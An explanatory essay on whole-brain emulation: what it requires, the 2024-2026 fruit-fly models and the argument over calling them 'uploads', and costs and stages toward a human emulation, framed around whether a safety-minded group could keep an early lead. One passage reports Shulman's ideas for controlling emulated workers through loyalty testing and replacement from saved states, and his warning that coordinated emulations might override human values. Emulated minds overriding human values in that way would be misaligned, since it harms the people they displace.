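# Staged development of whole-brain emulation and whether one group can hold an early lead

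## What whole-brain emulation is and what it requires

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into a computer. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, then use the scan to build a software model that behaves as that brain would have. Science fiction writers usually call this "uploading". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), an overview from the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, estimates that doing so is still a few decades away.

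Most of the field's vocabulary comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing tried to work out what an emulation would require. Its timeline forecasts are now dated, but later authors still use its definitions.

### Emulation, simulation and trained AI

A simulation, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, matches what a system does as seen from outside. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes, at some chosen level of description, so that the right behaviour comes out for the right reasons. They give the distinction a mathematical form. Suppose a brain has a state x(t) that changes from moment to moment under a rule f, given inputs I, and produces outputs O through a rule g:

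x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Requiring an emulation to match the original brain's behavior exactly is too strict a standard. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so small initial differences can grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise. Such a copy does things the original might well have done, but doesn't predict exactly what the original would do.

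*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But a diary contains far less information than the brain that wrote it, so many brains could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

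The same reasoning applies to chatbots in general. A large language model starts with random parameters, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) classes these systems as very successful simulations because they reproduce human output by means quite unlike a brain's. Brain-like AI falls somewhere between simulation and emulation, because engineers would build it from principles learned from brains without copying any particular brain.

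Sandberg and Bostrom describe several standards for how good a copy has to be. They distinguish an emulation that behaves like a typical member of the species from one that keeps the individual's memories and skills. They also list a more practical test, whether the emulation can fill a social role such as a job. They name but set aside the questions of whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the one scanned. The arguments about leads and safeguards don't require answers to those questions, because they depend on what emulations can do.

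### Scanning, neural modelling and computing power

The economist Robin Hanson (2012) states in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that emulation requires a way to scan brains at fine spatial and chemical resolution, good models of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and changes its own state, and a great deal of fast parallel computing.

Scanning at the necessary resolution currently destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Electron microscopes record the shape of neurons well but capture their chemistry poorly. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that this chemistry matters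 because receptor types and ion channels help determine how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires.

Neural modelling supplies the rules needed to run the map as a simulation. These cover how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds, and how synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish over minutes to weeks as the brain learns. Sandberg and Bostrom call turning a scan into a model "translation"; other authors call it "functionalization". On their account, if the rules for the parts are right and the parts are connected correctly, the large-scale activity should follow, even without a theory of how brains produce thought. Sandberg and Bostrom add that researchers would still need some higher-level understanding, at least to know which data to collect and how to tell whether the result works.

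Without such rules, even a perfect scan doesn't show how a brain's activity changes over time. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of all 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but no faithful emulation of the worm exists. Zanichelli and colleagues note that when recordings of living activity are missing, structure leaves many of a model's parameters undetermined, so very different models can fit the same map.

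Perfect rules would not be enough without a scan either, since they describe brains in general. In a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder argues that most of the differences between individuals are in the wiring rather than the rules. If so, modellers with the rules but no scan could at best build a generic human brain, without any particular person's memories or training.

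Computing power alone produces a simulation that looks more impressive than it is. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the human numbers, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They distributed the neurons according to grey-matter volume, estimated the likelihood of connections between regions from brain imaging, and drew the strengths and delays of individual synapses at random. The synapses never change, so the model cannot learn.

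The software can also save memory by regenerating synapses from a random-number seed whenever a neuron fires, instead of storing them. A human-scale simulation from 2005 had already used this method, and it took 50 days to compute one second of activity. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that regenerating synapses made the model a poor fit for emulation. A real person's wiring does not come from a seed, so the computer has to store all of it.

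An emulation would also need a simulated or robotic body and an environment, because people deprived of sensation and movement develop mental deficits within days. Sandberg and Bostrom expect simulating the body and environment to take only a small fraction of the computing needed to emulate the brain.

### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists eleven levels of detail for emulating a brain. The three coarsest represent abstract modules like those of early AI, connections between brain regions, and the average activity of groups of neurons. Level 4 represents every neuron and the signals it fires. Level 5 divides neurons into small compartments and tracks the voltages, currents and ion channels in each. Levels 6 to 9 add metabolites, proteins and protein complexes. Level 10 tracks single molecules, and level 11 tracks their quantum states.

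The demands on hardware rise steeply on the way down. These are their estimates for a human brain running at normal speed, with processing in floating-point operations per second:

| Level | What the model adds | Processing | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, spiking neural network | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 terabytes |
| 5, electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in compartments | 10²² | 10,000 terabytes |
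| 10, single molecules | Position and velocity of every molecule | 10⁴³ | about 3 × 10¹⁴ terabytes |

The level 5 figure is the product of 10¹⁵ compartments, a thousand operations per compartment per time step, and ten thousand time steps per second. Level 5 needs barely more memory than level 4 but ten thousand times the processing. LineShine's nodes have a combined peak speed of about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so on paper this existing machine is fast enough for level 4. Level 5 would take nearly four thousand such machines, and level 10 is out of reach.

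I would not lean on these numbers too hard. — 

Estimates of the computation required are debatable, as their authors acknowledge, and depend heavily on how finely each neuron is divided. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed about ten thousand compartments per neuron. Using a scenario from Zanichelli and colleagues with five compartments per neuron, djbinder calculates 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second before any shortcuts. Operation counts can also overstate a machine's ability to run an emulation. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and the speed at which processors exchange signals are now the tighter limits in mammal-sized models.

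Nobody knows where in the brain the small details stop mattering, so the level of detail that emulation needs is unknown. Physicists speak of scale separation when small-scale events affect a larger scale only through their combined effect. Computers have this property, so one can reproduce a program's logic exactly while ignoring the currents in the chips, but predicting the large swirls in a turbulent fluid requires computing the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that they are assuming the brain has a usable cut-off somewhere between atoms and whole regions, perhaps at the synapse, where a simple model of its effects might replace the detailed chemistry. Without such a cut-off, emulation is infeasible. Experiments have shown that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision, so small disturbances do sometimes affect behaviour.

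An informal poll of participants at the 2007 workshop produced a rough consensus for levels 4 to 6, with two participants more optimistic and two others suspecting that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the required level as unresolved, and name glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond) among the details whose importance remains unclear. Researchers can find out by emulating small nervous systems at several levels and seeing which versions behave like the animal.

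The level of detail in a brain model determines how much computing power and neuroscience an emulation requires. Coarse models run on modest computers but require a deep understanding of what each brain region computes. Fine-grained models need vastly more computing power but less theory, since the behaviour of molecules is better understood than that of brain regions. Extra computing power can therefore compensate for missing neuroscience, up to a point. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to include more detail than later ones because no one will know at first what can safely be left out.

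### What follows from being software

A running emulation is a program, so its operators can copy it, run it faster or slower, or delete it, as they can with other programs. They can also save its state, let it work for a week, and then restore the saved state.

Copying has the largest economic consequences. A human worker takes decades to raise and train, and the training serves only that worker. Hanson observes that an employer could train one emulation and then make as many copies as the hardware can run, each with the full skill of the original. Employers would choose which scanned people to copy based on ability and diligence, so Hanson expects trillions of copies of a few hundred people to make up most of the workforce. Since factories could then produce workers as well as machines, he thinks the economy might double every month or faster, compared with roughly every fifteen years now.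 His forecast applies standard economics to a lightly regulated market after the transition has settled, and it assumes cheap hardware.

Copies of an emulation can be temporary. Hanson imagines an emulated plumber who splits into a thousand copies each morning. Every copy does one two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor remembers working only two hours a day, although the copies together worked two thousand hours each day. Hanson suggests that copies who would rather not end could retire and run at a thousandth of their working speed, which would cost very little.

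Saved states add control that no employer has over people. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes saving a worker's state at regular intervals to find the moment of peak productivity, so that new copies can start from it. (Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members accept deletion in service of shared aims.) In a passage Hanson quotes in *Shulman On Superorgs*, Shulman also describes testing copies exhaustively for loyalty, then replacing each one after a short stint with a fresh copy of the same saved state, before its values can drift.

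Speed is the most doubtful of these advantages, at least early on. Hanson assumes that cost rises in proportion to speed up to about ten million times the human rate, so that a firm could replace its top 21 managers with one emulated person running 21 times faster. djbinder estimates that emulations on current hardware would run at about five times human speed, because the model must advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond and all the processors have to exchange signals before the next step can begin. At ten times human speed, the arithmetic alone would take longer than the time available for each step. Existing models are slower still. Schons describes a simplified human-scale model that ran 120 times slower than real time on about 14,000 graphics processors. The two estimates do not strictly conflict, because Hanson had a mature emulation economy in mind, but a plan that relies on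 the first emulations thinking thousands of times faster than their rivals needs better hardware than anyone has.

The number of emulations a group can run depends on how much computing power is available. djbinder estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips. If emulation first works when computers can barely manage it, the first group will have only a handful of emulated workers. But if there is a computing overhang, meaning that large amounts of computing power are already available, the group could use the same scan to create a large workforce almost at once.

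### Stages, leads and the order of arrival

Whoever first had such a workforce would hold unusual power, and could use it well or badly. Shulman warns that tightly coordinated groups of emulations might override human values. Some writers have therefore hoped that the first group to develop emulation will be safety-minded, meaning that it would use its advantage to build and test safeguards before emulation spreads, even if it gave up some profit or influence. Its lead is the time between when it reaches a capability and when the next group does.

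The features that make emulations useful also make a lead hard to protect. An emulation's files can leak, and rivals can repeat the research. Unsafe copies are emulations running outside the first group's safeguards, whether stolen, built independently by a rival, or altered in ways that change their values.

Three questions follow. The first is which cruder models will come before a human emulation, and whom they will help. These models include partial emulations, which cover part of a brain, or a whole brain in too little detail. The second is whether a safety-minded group that gets ahead can stay ahead until its safeguards are ready. The third is the order in which scanning, neural modelling and computing power will mature, which may change the answers to the first two.

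Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that how much warning society gets depends on which requirement for emulation is met last. If it is computing power, emulations of progressively larger animals should appear as computers improve, giving society some warning. If it is neural modelling, the scanners and computers will already be good enough, and a small project could go from emulating simple animals to emulating humans quickly, with little notice to anyone else.

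## The fruit-fly emulation and how quickly it spread

The fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, has the largest brain that anyone has both mapped completely and run as a model. The work was done publicly and in stages. In October 2024, researchers published a map of a fly's brain and a model that simulated it. A start-up put the model into a simulated body in March 2026. That September, news outlets reported a larger map, and within days hobbyists were running fly nervous systems in video games.

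### From a map to activity

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah et al., 2024) presents a map of the brain of one adult female fly, made from electron microscope images that another team had already released. Software traced the neurons, and fly laboratories around the world, central teams at Princeton and Cambridge, and volunteers corrected the tracing. The map contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them, and anyone can download it.

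The team also compared it with an earlier map of about half of another fly's brain. Cell counts and strong connections largely agreed, so one fly's wiring is a good guide to another's. But the main neurons of the mushroom body, a region flies use to learn about smells, varied a great deal between the two animals.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built a working model of 127,400 neurons from an earlier snapshot of the same map (*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, 2024). Most of the cells missing from the snapshot were light receptors, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

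They treated every cell as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models of a cell that fires. Inputs from other cells add up and push the neuron's voltage up or down. The charge leaks away all the time, so without fresh input the voltage drifts back to its resting value of −52 millivolts. If inputs arrive faster than they leak and the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires. It then sends a signal to every cell it connects to, drops back to its resting value, and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. In symbols:

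dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the voltage, V₀ is its resting value, and g is the input still acting on the cell. The voltage follows its input with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, and the input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When an upstream cell fires, g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two cells, upwards if the upstream cell is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. Under these equations, a single signal can raise a resting cell's voltage by the necessary 7 millivolts only if about 160 synapses connect the two cells, so signals from weaker connections have to combine.

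The number of synapses comes from the map, and the plus or minus sign comes from software that predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter from the images. Nearly all the other constants came from earlier experiments and models. The exception is the 0.275 millivolts, which the team chose so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 signals per second would make MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube (the proboscis), fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

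No cell in the model fires by itself, so the experimenters make some sensory neurons fire at a chosen rate and watch whether the activity spreads along the mapped connections to the motor neurons. Simulating one second took about five minutes on a single processor thread.

### What the model predicted

Shiu and colleagues concentrated on two behaviours with well-studied circuits: extending the proboscis to feed, and cleaning the antennae.

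Activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 simulation out of 100. So the result depends on the real wiring, even though the team had tuned one constant on this circuit. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight triggered MN9.

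The largest test was a screen of 106 types of neuron in the feeding region. For each type, the team bred flies in which those neurons fire under red light, switched on the light, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would trigger the movement, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and 4 of those did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but most types don't trigger the movement, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. Getting 10 of the 11 "yes" predictions right would be much harder to do by luck.

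I find the surprises more persuasive than the screen. 

In the model, a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppressed feeding, but too weakly to stop a fly that was tasting strong sugar. The same was true in living flies, although biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to weak salt. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same key cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the better-connected group would activate the cell strongly, though from the synapse counts alone one would expect both groups to activate it. Recordings from live flies matched the prediction.

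Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% matched the experiments. The figure falls to 84% without the screen, which included many easy negatives. The predictions cover which neurons respond to a stimulus, which trigger a movement and which are needed for it. They do not cover how a fly walks or how it puts actions in sequence.

Some of the misses have a clear cause. One cell type, Phantom, triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. It probably works by silencing another inhibitory cell, which has no effect in the model because every cell there is already silent at rest. A second type, Usnea, seems to rely on neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that the model leaves out. The results also depend on the assumption that the neurotransmitter glutamate is always inhibitory. When the team made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

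### Eon's fly in a simulated body

Shiu later joined Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that works on brain emulation. On 8 March 2026 Eon's chief executive, Andregg, announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that the company had connected the model to a simulated body. In the accompanying video a fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on and eats.

Eon Systems explained the method two days later in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The body is NeuroMechFly, a model with 87 joints that another group had built from an X-ray scan of a fly, and it moves inside a physics simulator. When the simulated fly touches food or collects dust, the program makes the matching sensory neurons fire. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards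 the body, and converts it into instructions such as a walking speed or a turn. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its sensory input changes, and the cycle repeats.

The brain model therefore chose among actions that other software carried out:

| Behaviour | What the brain model supplied | What engineers supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walking | Activity in a descending neuron that sets forward speed | Leg movements, from controllers trained to imitate real flies |
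| Turning | Activity in two types of steering neuron | The same controllers, and a hand-chosen rule for how sharply to turn |
| Cleaning the antennae | A signal from touch neurons to the neurons that trigger grooming | The foreleg movements |
| Feeding | A signal from taste neurons to MN9 | The body's feeding movement |

A living fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, and Eon used a handful. Eon didn't simulate any of the about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, that turn the brain's commands into coordinated steps. The video also shows a lot of activity from a separate model of the visual system, which Eon calls "decorative" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does.

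Andregg credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy", but Eon's technical post gives no measurement to support that number. It almost certainly comes from the 2024 paper that Andregg cites for the neuron model, which contains the same percentage. If so, it measures the accuracy of predictions about neurons in a brain without a body, not how closely the simulated fly's behaviour matches a real fly's. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross separately claimed 95% in a post that Human Progress republished as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. That figure probably refers to the screen of 106 cell types.

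The model's most serious omission is learning. Its synapses never change strength, so the fly cannot form long-term memories, as Andregg acknowledged. A human emulation with the same gap could not remember one day's work the next, which would rule out most of the jobs that make emulation valuable. The model also largely omits hunger, arousal and hormones, so unlike a real fly, the emulated one responds to sugar the same way whether or not it has just eaten.

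### The argument over "uploaded"

Critics objected mainly to the description. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on LessWrong, praises the engineering but argues that the body produces most of the visible behavior. It says that a short script that made the fly groom when dusty, feed when touching sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, adds in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body with built-in balance and gait can turn even badly timed signals into a convincing step. The foundation wants developers to compare activity inside the model with activity inside living flies, including in the circuit that serves as a fly's internal compass.

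Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and colleagues connected a model of the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly body, The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to train a network linking the two until the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so a simulated body's walking is evidently weak evidence that it is connected to the right brain model.

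The comparison with Eon is imperfect. Brunton's team trained the link between brain and body. The Transmitter reports that Eon did something similar, but Eon's own post describes trained walking controllers and links that engineers set by hand. An eLife reviewer of *The digital sphinx* noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so their wiring might help with a rhythmic task like walking. Another reviewer asked for a control with a random network in place of the worm's.

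Shiu and colleagues had already run a version of that control for feeding, and with scrambled wiring the sugar signal almost never reached MN9. The Eon fly would therefore probably have performed worse with a random brain, at least at feeding. But that evidence dates from 2024, and the video adds little to it.

Andregg defended the claim in an interview for The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), conceding that the fly is not a perfect replica but arguing that uploading has levels. Shiu conceded more to the critics, telling The Transmitter that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. The LessWrong essay objects that, if uploading has levels, the 2024 brain model would already have been a partial upload, as would any model that uses anatomical wiring.

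Some of the criticism went too far. Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge that the model lacked neurotransmitters and connection strengths, but it has crude estimates of both. Still, "uploaded" suggests that a particular fly now lives in a computer, whereas Eon's fly is a partial emulation that combines one animal's brain wiring with another's body and cannot learn.

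### The male map and the hobbyists' flies

Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the next map, which includes the nerve cord, on 3 September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It covers about 166,700 neurons in an adult male, including the motor neurons that move the muscles, so researchers can in principle use a model to follow a signal from the senses to the legs. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the map as the product of a decade-long partnership between Google and the Janelia research campus in Virginia. Even when AI does the tracing, people need years to check and label a map of this size.

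On 5 September Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student in computer science at Georgia Tech, showed a fly in Minecraft whose simulated neurons helped choose its actions. *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), credits Smith with starting the craze. *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the project took two days with help from OpenAI's GPT-6. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that by 7 September programmers were demonstrating versions trained to play Doom and Super Mario 64. By mid-September, others had made the fly park cars and slice kebabs.

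The hobbyists built on each other's work as well as the scientists'. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), the documentation for one home-made system, credits its neuron constants to Shiu and colleagues and its timing scheme to the Doom version. The system simulates all 166,700 neurons on a consumer graphics card, running about one and a half times as fast as a living fly's brain. It receives visual input from a webcam, and its motor neurons drive a small walking machine.

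One of the Minecraft versions is small enough to copy easily. Its makers dropped connections with fewer than five synapses and stored the rest in a 46.6-megabyte file, as Pinheiro (2026) explains in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft*. The file compresses to about 23 megabytes, the size of a few phone photographs, and comes with the game add-on.

These flies are no closer to being uploads than Eon's was. According to 虎嗅网, people involved describe them as real wiring combined with human-designed rules. Shiu and colleagues had fitted their model's one adjustable constant to a feeding circuit in a female brain, and playing Doom does not test whether that constant suits a male's nerve cord.

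Publication made the spread possible, but it does not fully explain the speed. According to HHMI Janelia's *Release notes* (2026), the first public version of the male map came out in October 2025, eleven months before the craze, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the data with credit. Seventeen months passed between the 2024 model and Eon's video. In September 2026 many people heard about the map at once, and some of them had AI that could write most of the code.

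Copying an emulation takes much less work than making one, which is a worry for any group hoping to keep a lead. The fruit-fly map took years of imaging and checking, but a newcomer could simply download it. A rival who obtained a human scan and a working neuron model would likewise need only the computers to run them, although Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4 estimate implies a file more than a hundred million times larger than the Minecraft fly's.

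The fly emulation provides no evidence about how easily a rival could obtain those files, because nobody had to steal anything. The mapmakers wanted people to download their data, and Shiu and colleagues had published their equations and constants in a journal. Eon released no code with its announcement, and the documented hobbyist versions used the public map and the 2024 model instead.

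## The stages between a fly and a human

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, so researchers plan to approach it by way of other animals. In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed how far the work had got in the worm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. Leaving out the fly, they found this:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | Models |
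| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten times over | About half the neurons, for minutes | 136 neurons steering a simulated body towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing still being checked | About 80% of the brain, once a second | Circuits for eye movements and for holding position in moving water |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, mostly unchecked | Up to 1 million neurons near the surface, twice a second | About 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
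| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | About 100 neurons per probe, during surgery | All 86 billion neurons, with estimated wiring |

Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain if it captures at least 90% of the neurons at once. No team has managed that in any animal.

Mapping is ahead of recording, and the gap widens as brains get bigger. Mapping uses preserved tissue, which can be stored for years before it is imaged, while recording has to capture living cells as they signal. Researchers usually do this by making active neurons glow, but brain tissue scatters the light. In a mouse, microscopes cannot pick out single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete brain recordings to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future in mice and permanently in humans.

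The larval zebrafish is easier to record because it is transparent. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours while it reacted to moving patterns and flashes of light. They then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Once people finish checking the tracing of its neurons, modellers will have both wiring and activity for most of one vertebrate's brain. However, the recording sampled each neuron only about once a second, and some zebrafish neurons fire in bursts of 40 to 50 signals a second. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026).

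### Why the worm still has no convincing emulation

Critics of brain emulation often cite the worm C. elegans. Biologists mapped its 300 neurons forty years ago, and a home computer could easily simulate them, but no model reproduces more than a few of the worm's behaviours.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl. Its neurons sent commands to the body but received no sensory signals back. BAAIWorm, from 2024, added that feedback, and its simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical as a real one does. The model includes fewer than half of a real worm's neurons and reproduces only that one behaviour. The team checked its cell models against electrical recordings from five neurons and assigned values to the others by grouping similar cells. They then adjusted the synapses until activity in the network resembled activity in real worms.

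The adjusting was necessary because the map does not show how each cell responds to its inputs, and many of the worm's signals do not follow the wiring. The worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides, which can reach cells that the releasing cell does not touch. In one experiment, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from predictions based on the map. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides.

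Better recordings would help, but the worm is hard to record. Schons explains that its head is only 50 micrometres wide and swings by nearly twice that width every second, while its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. One of the larger datasets covers about 60 worms for 16 minutes each. Another team pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 time steps, or 14 seconds. If the trend in their results continues, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

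Money and organisation have played a part too. The necessary skills and data are scattered across many laboratories, and nobody has paid for one team to bring them together.

In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student who works on worm emulation, proposes adding the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Still, the difficulty of modelling the worm is only weak evidence that attempts to model larger brains will fail. Most of the worm's neurons seem to signal through gradual changes in voltage instead of the sharp spikes common in fish and mammals, and it relies unusually heavily on neuropeptides. The fly model did better even though it had far more neurons and only one fitted constant.

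### Data as the bottleneck

The worm's problem is general. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page summary of the report, the main barrier to better emulations is a shortage of good experimental data, ahead of hardware or algorithms. This is hard to dispute for small animals, since a single 1980s computer chip could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way to work around the missing recordings. In animals small enough to record almost completely, researchers would collect data on wiring, chemistry and activity from the same individuals, and stimulate neurons to see what effect each one has. They would use the results to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. They could then apply this method to a mouse or human brain that they had scanned but not recorded. The route to a human emulation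 depends on this step, and nobody has shown that it works. Schons calls it speculative and "surprisingly underexplored".

According to the summary, an emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and could be ready within the decade. Schons expects an accurate fly or zebrafish emulation in three to eight years, and the Allen Institute gives the same range. These forecasts are not independent, because Schons led the report and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute co-wrote it. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose on the report's website that another co-author, Shiu, holds equity in Eon. Schons bases the dates on conversations with experts and on guesses from technological trends. The dates also depend on someone funding the work, in a field where fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

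### What a mouse map would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. Schons reports the figures as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years.

Proofreading is expensive because tracing software makes mistakes that people have to find by eye. The software may break one neuron into several pieces or fuse two neurons into one. Checking a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes. A mouse neuron has many more branches and can take 40 hours or more.

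Google Research released a tracing program called PATHFINDER in 2025. It was trained to recognize the shapes of neurons using thousands that people had already checked. Before joining two fragments, it scores how plausible the combined shape would be, and it rejects many of the errors that a person would otherwise have to fix. Schons says it cuts proofreading by a factor of about 80. That would reduce Wellcome's $7–21 billion proofreading estimate to roughly $90–260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging.

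A separate figure is consistent with this. Google Research found that training on artificial neuron shapes reduced tracing errors by 4.4%, and estimates that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If proofreading time falls in proportion to errors, the whole brain would take about 3,600 person-years without the improvement. At $100,000 per person-year, that would cost about $360 million.

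Other researchers are trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, makes each cell produce its own combination of proteins, which shows up as a colour code under the microscope. Software can use the code to match fragments of the same neuron across a gap. In tests on mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing about eight times as accurate as using a single colour.

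These savings are still forecasts. PATHFINDER's figure comes from tracing axons, the long output fibres of neurons, in one block of mouse cortex, and other regions may be harder. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) still describes manual proofreading as the bottleneck, even for a fly. Schons prices a first mouse map at $100 million in one passage and in the low hundreds of millions in another. The McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years.

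Schons expects later mouse maps to cost only tens of millions of dollars each, because the microscopes would already be paid for. That saving would go to the microscopes' owner, while a rival starting from nothing would have to buy its own unless the owner published the map. A simple thousandfold scaling from mouse to human gives a cost of about $100 billion for the first human map, which few organisations besides governments could afford.

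A mouse emulation would require more than a perfect map of the mouse's brain. Schons roughly estimates that a convincing one would cost $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human emulation would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. The human figure is lower than the cost that simple scaling gives for a map alone, so Schons must be assuming that scanning will get much cheaper. Schons allows that costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

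### Five kinds of crude emulation

Developers can stop short of a human emulation by emulating a smaller brain, modeling only part of a brain, simplifying the cells, building an average brain instead of an individual's, or training a model on recordings without a full scan. They can combine these shortcuts, which differ in what they lead to and what harm they could do.

Emulating smaller brains is the most direct route to a human emulation, because researchers hope it will teach them to predict function from structure. An accurate fly or mouse emulation would be useful for studying disease and might replace some animal experiments. It would be no threat by itself, since a mouse cannot run a company or write software, but people's response to it could be dangerous. Zanichelli and colleagues think success in mice would probably trigger massive investment in human emulation, and a safety-minded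 group could then face many more competitors.

Modelling part of a brain helps researchers develop useful methods, but joining the parts together would not be simple. The Allen Institute's model of mouse visual cortex has about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, and the modellers supply the signals that would normally arrive from the eyes through the thalamus. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex and used random noise to replace input from outside the region. A complete emulation would need the real long-range connections. AI developers, however, might copy the way a piece of cortex learns without needing the rest of the brain, so crude, partial emulations could contribute to brain-like AI well before anyone emulates a person.

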